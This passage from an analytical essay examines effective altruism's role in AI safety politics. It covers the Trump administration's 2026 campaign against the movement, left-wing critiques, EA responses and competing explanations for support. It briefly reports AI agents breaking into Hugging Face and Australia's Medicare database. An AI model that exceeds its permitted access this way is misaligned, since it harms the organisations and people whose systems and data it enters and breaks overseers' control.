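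Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Both men had good commercial reasons to disagree. But Hubinger used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, and Amodei took the Giving What We Can pledge early on, so their agreement is not entirely independent of the network Goertzel describes.

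The evidence supports a weaker version of the charge. Coxon probably had contact with effective altruists before he joined an AI company, and he may well have chosen his timing carefully. The claim that others helped him plan it is a guess. A background in effective altruism would explain why he was looking for danger inside AI companies, but Hubinger could see the same work and thought Coxon's description was accurate.

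### Paying for journalism

Donors concerned about AI safety also pay for reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, trains reporters and places them in newsrooms. In October 2026 it promised to spend $10 million on newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Like the funding for fellows in Congress, this money mainly influences which subjects get attention, because a newspaper with a paid AI reporter will run more stories about AI.

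Tarbell also publishes the newsletter Transformer. Its editor, Hashim, previously ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gage's totals come from Transformer's campaign finance tracker, and anyone can check them against the official filings. Hashim and Irwin's judgement in Transformer that Leading the Future was "in dire straits" deserves more caution, because the group opposes policies that many of Tarbell's funders support. They also note that Transformer's reporting helped prompt the protests at OpenAI, after which Brockman took back his $25 million.

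## Autumn 2026: the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, days after the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, Donald Trump's administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Officials and their allies accused effective altruists of putting foreigners and animals ahead of Americans, behaving like a cult, inventing the fear of AI and helping China. Some of these charges have a basis in what effective altruists write and do. By November Trump was speaking more mildly about AI's risks, but he still opposed strict rules.

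### How the campaign unfolded

The administration first quarrelled with Anthropic over a contract. Earlier in 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded with a jibe about "defective altruism", as Futrelle (2026) recounts in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* Forlini quotes Hegseth complaining, apparently about the same dispute, of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

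David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who still advises Trump, had been criticising effective altruism for several years. He says organisations linked to it form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Breitbart and the New York Post published similar criticism, and in May a Breitbart columnist warned of EA's "sinister globalist goal".

Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September. The following Monday, chip stocks fell and Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who put the call on speaker in front of an audience. Trump said "The robots will not be taking over" and "The whole thing is a hoax." Scribner (2026) reports the call in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*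 (2026) reports that Trump also called efforts to slow AI politically motivated or a Chinese scheme. On social media, he wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

By 15 September the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) credits the picture to @DoWCTO. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 19 September Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the AI industry and said he would create an "AI Force".

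The most detailed attack was a memo that circulated inside the White House that week or the next. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported on 24 September, in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, that its author was a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which makes it sound more official than it was.

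The memo names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who "built" the EA network. Dario Amodei was an early member of Giving What We Can, but he did not found it, and he says he is not an effective altruist. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had also called for a slowdown, but Curi and Caputo's sources say Trump's allies chose Amodei because his politics and his focus on safety made him an easy target. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because "Dario's a little too weird".

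### Foreigners, shrimp and future people

The memo accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and "possible machine minds over Americans". Much of the movement's money goes abroad, but Singer's drowning child argument gives a distant stranger the same weight as a neighbour, not more. Effective altruists give abroad because lives cost far less to save there. If the difference is really about 180-fold, as Quillette's history of the movement claims, even a donor who valued one American as highly as 100 foreigners should give abroad.

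A July essay in the magazine Compact, republished by Pirate Wires (2026), makes the philosophical version of the charge. It begins with a parent who loves a daughter's smile more than a stranger's, and claims that effective altruists regard this preference as an "evolutionary defect". Many effective altruists do try to be impartial when they give to charity, but those who take the Giving What We Can pledge promise a tenth of their income and keep the rest for their families and everything else. Coefficient Giving has also funded work that mainly benefits Americans. Olvera points out that it was the first big funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more house-building.

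The line about shrimp refers to a real concern of some effective altruists, who argue that shrimp can suffer and worry about them because there are so many. About a tenth of the money in the wider network goes to animal welfare. A person can think that the suffering of a billion shrimp matters without valuing any one of them above a child.

The memo's claim about future people is closer to the texts, because strong longtermism can put people who don't exist yet ahead of the living. But respondents to the 2024 survey did not favour longtermist causes over helping people now, and Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending doesn't depend on future generations.

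The movement's agenda also includes the welfare of AI systems, which MacAskill wants more work on. But the memo's argument would need evidence that effective altruists want to put these systems before people, and longtermists usually treat losing control to AI as a catastrophe.

### Whether effective altruism is a cult

The New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult", and the memo describes it similarly. Some people who know the movement well agree. Torres, who used to work on existential risk, calls it "a dangerous cult" and recalls a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk calling it "the devil" in 2019. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, written by an early follower, makes the narrower complaint that the movement became "entangled with cults" and wasted years on dead ends.

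The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* separates "Normie EA", the part that would appeal to anyone who wants better advice on giving, from the movement's stranger side. Tens of thousands of people give to charities that GiveWell recommends, and most of them probably never meet another effective altruist. A much smaller group work, live and socialise together, as Karnofsky and his housemates from OpenAI did in 2017.

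That is a good reason to worry about groupthink and conflicts of interest, but a cult usually has a leader who controls its members and makes it hard for them to leave. Effective altruism has no leader. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that this was good, even if it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Effective altruists also disagree in public about whether to pause AI, whether to work for AI companies and whether the far future should come first. A small group on the movement's fringe could still behave like a cult, and critics who know of one should name it and describe what it does.

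### Whether effective altruists invented the fear of AI

According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". This is largely true if "pipeline" means the courses, fellowships and grants that bring people into AI safety. Olvera calls these programmes "pipelines". Donors linked to the movement also helped pay for Horizon's fellows in Congress and for RAND's work on AI.

But I. J. Good described self-improving machines decades before the movement existed, and new AI models seem to have done more than effective altruists to alarm Hinton and Bengio. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at an effective altruism conference in October, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers, "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". He probably gives them too much credit, because AI systems that break into other people's computers would have worried the public anyway. The pioneers'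 main achievement was to have specialists and proposals ready when the break-ins happened.

Singer argues that effective altruists have been right about AI, since they warned a decade ago that it might not do what people wanted. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, another at Australia's Medicare health database, and similar incidents involving Anthropic's agents. They make it much harder to call the whole problem a hoax. But they fall far short of AI taking over the world, so they don't settle the part of the argument that Trump was mocking.

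Olvera describes people who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50% as a loud minority. After many conversations, she suspects that more of them privately believe the chance is smaller but "convey certainty to spur action". If she is right, some campaigners are exaggerating, and the administration has a fair complaint about them. But the typical AI safety leader's estimate of 25% would also strike most people as a prediction of doom.

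### Whether the movement's policies would help China

The administration's most practical argument is that safety rules would let China overtake the United States. This is a reasonable objection to some proposals, such as a pause that Chinese companies don't join.

But Amodei wanted companies worldwide to slow down, and China rejected the idea, so it is hard to see his appeal as a Chinese scheme. Several policies that effective altruists support would also hold China back. Olvera knows people in AI safety who work on stopping companies from evading chip export controls, and Longview Philanthropy wants democracies to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. Jacobin has accused the movement of stoking tensions with China.

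Sacks also believes that safety advocates want "Global AI Governance", which he calls a power grab by bureaucrats and "globalist institutions". Many advocates do want international rules. But some funders close to the movement are paying for research on how to stop governments from using AI to seize too much power, which counts against his claim of a power grab.

### What critics on the left say

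Left-wing magazines also criticized the movement, without taking Trump's side. In The Nation, Futrelle mocks the idea of a conspiracy but thinks the movement's excesses are "far worse" than alarm about AI. Gyauch-Lewis argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic, 2026) that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy" they wanted to build.

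This theory fits Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he was getting rich so he could give the money away. It is less convincing for donors such as Moskovitz and Tuna, who have spent over a decade giving away most of their fortune. It also can't be true of the whole Silicon Valley elite, because some of its members, including Sacks, Huang and Marc Andreessen, are among the fiercest opponents of the movement's views on AI.

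| Subject | On the right | On the left |
|---|---|---|
| Character | New York Post: a "wacky cult" | Torres: "a dangerous cult" |
| Anthropic | Pirate Wires: "founded on EA principles" | Torres: "basically an EA organization" |
| Rich donors | Breitbart: "far-left" billionaires who want global control | Gyauch-Lewis: oligarchs who want an excuse |
| Who gets the money | The memo: foreigners before citizens | Jacobin: increasingly, other effective altruists |
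| Effect on AI | Trump's allies: holds the industry back | Jacobin: pays for research that makes AI more capable |

Both sides think a small, wealthy and close-knit group has too much influence, and there is good evidence for that. Pirate Wires counts $1.25 billion from six grantmakers close to the movement in 2025. The total shows how much depends on a few donors, but it is not a budget for AI campaigning, because most of it probably came from Coefficient Giving, which also funds global health.

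Jacobin complains that too little of the money reaches distant strangers, while the memo complains that strangers come first. Moving money to answer one complaint would make the other worse.

Some Democrats with interests in the industry are as hostile as Trump's allies. One anonymous Democratic donor, a technology entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that what they said about AI safety was "bullshit". This is the opinion of one person with a financial interest, so it is weak evidence of what Democrats in general think.

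### How effective altruists replied

Singer replied on 20 October that the movement was about helping others as effectively as possible, not about shrimp. He credits GiveWell's donors with $1.4 billion in gifts that should save more than 340,000 lives, which works out at about $4,100 per life. He contrasts this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he says have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. This is a strong reply to the charge that effective altruists don't care about people, but it will not persuade someone who thinks a government owes much more to its own citizens than to foreigners.

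Singer also praises effective altruists for having "inspired" the leaders of AI companies to call for a slowdown. Trump's allies could quote this as an admission that the movement influenced those leaders.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was milder, telling AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" that people sometimes misunderstand them, and that the movement should explain them better. He said effective altruism and AI safety are not the same thing, though the movement now emphasizes AI safety most.

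Olvera, a former diplomat, answered by listing results unrelated to AI. Effective altruists helped pay for the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine, campaigns to remove lead from paint and turmeric, and work to ban the pesticides most often used in suicides. She also complained that much of the movement was staying silent while others defined it. She wrote that most AI safety work is "boring and invisible", and includes studying cyberattacks and recording how AI systems fail.

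These replies correct the idea that effective altruists care only about AI. They do less to answer critics who object to how much influence a few donors have over AI policy, because a good record on malaria is irrelevant to that objection.

### What happened afterwards

Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, about two weeks after promising an AI Force. It is a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026).

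But he had not changed his mind about regulation. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). Conservative attacks on the movement have also continued. The website Townhall published another, Atwell's *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026), on 6 December.

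Trump's softer tone may have come from the hacking incidents, the midterm elections or advice from his officials. None of his remarks in November suggests that effective altruists persuaded him.

There is no good evidence that the campaign changed public opinion of effective altruism. The Economist put the movement on its cover in October as "this century's biggest idea", and Singer cites the magazine's polling as evidence that it "enjoys majority support among those who are familiar with its tenets". He gives neither the percentage nor the question. The wording matters because respondents would probably be more likely to approve after reading that effective altruists use evidence to do good than after reading about their work on shrimp welfare.

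Support among people who know the movement also differs from support among the public. If a tenth of adults were familiar with it and 60% of those approved, 6% of all adults would be supporters. Singer compares the result with Trump's net approval rating of minus 26, but that rating covers everyone. A single poll in October can't show whether the September attacks raised or lowered support.

The same problem arises with opinion about AI risk. Forlini writes that hostility to AI "seems to have grown" since the campaign began, and cites Politico's poll about AI destroying humanity. The poll could show growth only if Politico had also asked the question before 14 September. Even if it did show growth, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the news of the Australian hack would be more likely causes than a slogan about a philosophy that, as Futrelle points out, most Americans have never heard of.

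The campaign does not seem to have scared people away from the movement. Robinson told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now" and pointed to attendance at the October conference in New York. But engagement with his organisation's programmes was already growing in 2025, so the campaign may explain little of the interest.

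## Competing explanations of the support

Donald Trump's allies think effective altruists spread their views on AI with money, while effective altruists tend to credit their arguments. Journalists and scholars have offered at least five other explanations: an expert community that was ready when politicians wanted advice, progress in AI itself, the authority of famous scientists, the interests of AI companies, and technologists' flattering view of themselves. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different things. The money and the arguments were both in place years before 2023, so neither can explain why support rose so quickly that year.

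### Money and a ready-made community

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, makes the best-known case that money explains the support. In this account, Washington advisers funded by Open Philanthropy pushed catastrophic risk to the top of the agenda, possibly at the expense of other concerns. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that these advisers were skewing the debate, and one source called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

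The main objection is that paying for an adviser doesn't make anyone take the advice. For *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss (2024) interviewed 53 people connected with legal work on existential risk and observed one of their organisations from the inside. One advocate recalled that lawmakers often replied that they had "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". The institution that pays an adviser's salary also may not bear the cost. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Georgetown University kept paying Ben Buchanan, who had led a project at CSET, while he worked for the government. But the government reimbursed the university every month.

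A second explanation attributes the support more to people than to payments. Campos and Schiff argue in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the field already had researchers, donors and contacts in the leading AI companies when ChatGPT appeared. When politicians suddenly wanted advice, hardly anyone else had spent years preparing it.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues call this group an "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and follows safety research on the forums. Each step gives the student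 new colleagues who hold the same views. Because members work in industry, universities and policy organisations, the community keeps some influence in all three.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to warn that a close-knit group relying on trust and reputation may stop hearing criticism. But researchers in any specialised field share journals, funders and career advice, so it is hard to tell how unusual AI safety is without another scientific field for comparison.

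*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how closed the community is by counting who writes papers with whom. It covers 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics, drawn from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. But about half of these authors had used keywords from both fields, so the separation is less complete than it sounds. The safety field also includes people who work on making AI systems robust, which doesn't require an interest in effective altruism.

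In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students mapped 200 prominent safety papers by 1,815 authors. Elite universities were at the centre of the network, while Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated less with outsiders. People with several affiliations made up under 10% of the authors but over 60% of the best-connected ones. The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but remain independent. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, reaches the same conclusion and adds evidence from job advertisements.

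This looks more like an ordinary, well-connected field than a sect. But the students chose the papers by hand, partly from lists on LessWrong. One commenter pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, so a larger sample might give a different result.

A community's preparation also can't make politicians start worrying. It can explain whose proposals they picked up once they were worried, but the community could have waited another 20 years for that worry to begin.

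### The argument, the technology and the scientists

Effective altruists usually say they found the argument convincing. In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) describes Singer's story of the drowning child as a turning point for many young members. After first hearing it, Levov and some friends spent an afternoon trying to refute it, but it kept bothering them.

Moral arguments have also brought people to AI safety. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) cites a computer science student who said that the case for AI safety had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the study of how much the lives of possible future people matter.

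Some philosophers think the argument is too weak for the attention it gets. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the claim that advanced AI systems will seek power, and says governments' unprecedented concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) say the case for existential risk rests on unstated assumptions. They would rather study how people build AI into society than imagine the worst possible outcome. Even if these criticisms are right, the argument could still explain the support, because weak arguments often persuade people.

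The next explanation is that AI improved much as the movement had warned it would. Hinton and Bengio say this is why they changed their minds. Similarly, according to Qureshi's notes on a 2026 podcast, Anthropic's Mythos model "woke the government up" to AI's risks. But the same models did not persuade LeCun or Gebru. A new chatbot could make one person think of extinction and another think of cheating in exams, so somebody still had to connect AI's progress to the risk of extinction.

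Famous scientists helped to build this support. Campos and Schiff single out three events in 2023: the letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google, and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Bliss notes that the three most-cited AI researchers all signed the statement. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. But scientists disagree, and a politician who wanted reassurance could have quoted LeCun instead. Hinton and Bengio had also signed the mild letter of 2015, but few politicians noticed it.

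### Companies' interests and technologists' self-image

Some critics of the industry think AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it helps them. These critics argue that the talk makes AI products sound powerful, which attracts investors. It also leads governments to ask executives for advice, which lets the executives recommend that companies regulate themselves, and it draws attention away from the harm the products do now.

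*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether each of these effects occurs and whether talk of extinction causes it. Executives are prominent in discussions of AI policy, but other people take part too. Companies in many industries also prefer to regulate themselves, even where there is no talk of extinction.

There is better evidence that companies influence research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that papers from corporate laboratories receive a disproportionate share of citations in generative AI, and are even more dominant in research on safety and reliability. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the editors of the journal issue containing Ahmed's study believe a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what computer scientists can publish. This is compatible with the map of 200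 papers, since companies can produce widely read work while universities connect the people who read it.

Taillandier and her colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how effective altruists see themselves. Their three combined studies, on tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety, included 217 interviews. In each area, they found people without formal training who used rankings and estimates to challenge established experts. One interviewee said of the movement's founders, "So, everybody is self-taught."

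Effective altruists relied on trials and costs when assessing work on tropical diseases, and sometimes revised their estimates when the evidence changed. For AI safety, they relied much more on intuition about how much good success would do, as an investor might when backing a risky start-up. Taillandier and her colleagues think this approach fits a belief common among entrepreneurs, that gifted people who take risks are best placed to change the world. Software founders may find the idea that a few clever outsiders could save humanity especially attractive.

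The interviews are good evidence of how people in the movement talk but weaker evidence of why donors gave, because the study did not compare the donors with similar technologists who heard the same case and declined to give.

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of most of the first four hope that technology will free people from their biological limits. In a 2024 paper, they trace the histories of these ideas and the people who held them, and conclude that the race to build human-level AI continues the eugenics movement's dream of perfecting humanity. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies their argument to AI companies' safety plans, which it criticises for measuring catastrophic danger while leaving out harm to Black people.

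Part of this history is well documented. Campos and Schiff agree that transhumanists founded the first institutes to study AI risk. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told Taillandier that effective altruism was "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense".

But similar beliefs have led people to opposite conclusions about AI. Yudkowsky's institute was founded in 2000 to build advanced AI faster, then turned to the dangers in 2005 after its staff realised that a superintelligent system might kill everyone. Today Guillaume Verdon and the effective accelerationists share the hope of a technological future and want AI developed faster. Shared intellectual origins can explain why these people argue with one another so much, but they don't explain which side a senator or a teachers' union will take, or show whether an idea is true.

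### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Money and placed staff | Support rises with funding and is strongest among people whom the donors pay |
| A ready-made community | Politicians who want advice take up proposals that already exist |
| The force of the argument | People who hear the case are persuaded, whatever AI can do at the time |
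| AI progress | Support jumps after impressive new models, even among people with no link to the movement |
| Famous scientists | Support jumps after their warnings, and officials quote them |
| Company interests | AI companies want the rules, and their critics don't |
| Technologists' self-image | Support is concentrated in the technology industry |

The explanations' predictions about timing are the easiest to check. The movement lost its second-largest donor when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its views on AI began to spread soon afterwards. In March 2023 the British government's white paper on AI described existential risk only as "high impact, low probability". That November the same government hosted a summit about it.

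Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning as early as 1960 that machines might come to dominate people. Governments had more than 60 years to respond to this argument, which suggests that a good argument alone was not enough to make them act.

This is strong evidence that progress in AI determined the timing of the support. It doesn't rule out a delayed effect of money, because grants made in 2017 were still producing results when ministers needed advisers in 2023. Timing also can't separate the effect of the models from that of the scientists' warnings, since Hinton and Bengio spoke out within months of ChatGPT's release and partly because of it.

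ChatGPT seems to have changed who was willing to speak in public more than it changed the typical AI researcher's estimate of the risk of extinction. Bliss cites an AI Impacts survey from August 2022, before ChatGPT, in which nearly half of the AI researchers who replied put that risk at 5–10%. The median answer a year later was also about 5%.

Many people with no money from effective altruists agree with them about the danger from AI. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters endorsed the statement on extinction, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, the figure was about 40%. When Field asked whether technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, academics and engineers outside AI safety averaged 3.7 to 4 on a five-point scale, where 4 means "agree".

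Donors can't have paid all these people, and most of the voters don't work in technology. But people can agree with a sentence without giving anything up, and donors close to the movement had funded the organisation that wrote the sentence.

Support also continued after the disgrace of the movement's best-known donor. Ahmed and her colleagues wrote in 2024 that the community was "still going strong". Levov attended a conference in New York in October 2025, and 34th Street's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) reports on a revived student club at the University of Pennsylvania.

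Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell in 2023 and 2024, even as governments were setting up AI safety institutes. Officials evidently could worry about AI without liking effective altruism. But this doesn't clearly show whether AI safety as a cause could survive without the movement's money, because Open Philanthropy kept funding it.

Effective altruists have had much less political success with their other causes. Taillandier and her colleagues found them throughout the cultured meat business, as donors, founders and staff. One interviewee guessed that they made up 20–40% of the people involved. Yet Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cultured meat in 2024. Carrick Flynn's well-funded campaign on pandemic prevention also failed. Global health had long received more of the movement's money than any other cause, but the Trump administration still cut foreign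 aid.

The comparison is rough because animal welfare gets only about a tenth of the network's money and faces powerful opposition from cattle farmers, while most donations to global health pay for bed nets and medicine rather than advice for politicians. Still, if money alone could produce political support, the movement should have more victories outside AI.

AI companies did not behave as the theory about their interests predicts. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and investors in AI funded a super PAC to fight state regulation. The theory better explains why the laws that passed were weak, since companies helped defeat or soften stricter proposals.

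### Why influence is hard to measure

Funders look for people who already share their concerns. If a researcher warns about AI after receiving a grant, the grant may have changed the researcher's mind, or the researcher may have received it because they already held that view. The same uncertainty applies to fellowships in Congress, where the fellow and the office choose each other. A senator who takes an AI fellow was probably already interested in AI.

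A fairer test would take only offices that wanted a fellow and compare those that got one with those that didn't. If the offices with fellows later introduced more bills on catastrophic risk, the fellows probably made a difference. The programmes should have the records for this comparison, but nobody has published one.

Effective altruists' influence is harder to judge when their allies support the same policy for different reasons. The Washington Examiner notes that both effective altruists and national security hawks favour export controls on chips. When Congress or the Commerce Department tightens those controls, either group could claim credit, and the hawks have had more supporters in government.

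Even when a grant clearly led to a result, it may have made little difference. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, who wins a grant and makes a discovery. If ten other teams were working on the same question, one of them would probably have found the answer anyway, so the grant achieved little. They point out that environmental groups can at least measure carbon emissions or water quality, while people trying to prevent a unique disaster have no such measure and must rely on indirect signs.

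These signs are often easy to count but hard to interpret. For example, the Inquirer reports that the campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The view count doesn't show how many viewers changed their minds or wrote to a politician.

Campaigners and critics also both gain by making effective altruism look more powerful than it is. Campaigners have to show donors that their money worked, and critics want someone to blame for a whole policy. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) discusses a plan for AI policy by a bipartisan group of senators. The press noticed the plan's emphasis on innovation, but it also had a section on guarding against risks. A fundraiser could cite that section as a success for the movement, and a critic could cite it as a sign of undue influence over the senators,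 who might have written it without any help from the movement.

A claim of influence is most believable when it goes against the speaker's interest, so RAND's admission that it gave initial recommendations for Biden's executive order is better evidence than a grantee's annual report or a hostile memo.

### Which explanation fits which group

**Donors.** The argument itself best explains the donors' support. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna were giving to AI safety years before ChatGPT, and nobody paid them to. Technologists' self-image probably explains why the argument appealed to software founders in particular. Tallinn checked it for errors as he would check code, and Karnofsky trusted the judgement of a few clever friends when the recognised experts had little to offer. But self-image can't fully explain the support, because Marc Andreessen and David Sacks have similar backgrounds and reached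 the opposite conclusion.

Progress in AI best explains why some famous scientists changed their minds. For younger researchers, the community and its money matter more, since they can now build a career on fellowships and grants that hardly existed in 2015. Funding used to discourage work on AI safety. A computer science professor told Taillandier and her colleagues that if he worked on it he would "stop getting funding" and could support fewer students. People who joined the field under those conditions were probably sincere. The motives of people who join today are harder to judge, because some might just want a good job.

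**Politicians** needed both a reason to act and people with proposals to advise them. ChatGPT, and later the break-ins by AI agents, gave them the reason, and the effective altruism community already had the proposals and advisers. Famous scientists made the subject respectable. Funding mattered mostly indirectly, because it paid for the community. It probably affected the details of policy, such as the reporting rules in Biden's order, more than whether politicians cared about AI. Company lobbying helps explain why licensing requirements failed and disclosure requirements passed.

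No single explanation covers all the NGOs. Money best explains specialist groups such as the Center for AI Safety, whose founders were already worried about AI but which could not have grown so quickly without large donors. It is a poor explanation for the teachers' unions, Common Sense Media and the Catholic Church, which existed long before effective altruism. They joined the debate because AI had reached classrooms, children's phones and weapons, and most of them would probably have joined without the movement.
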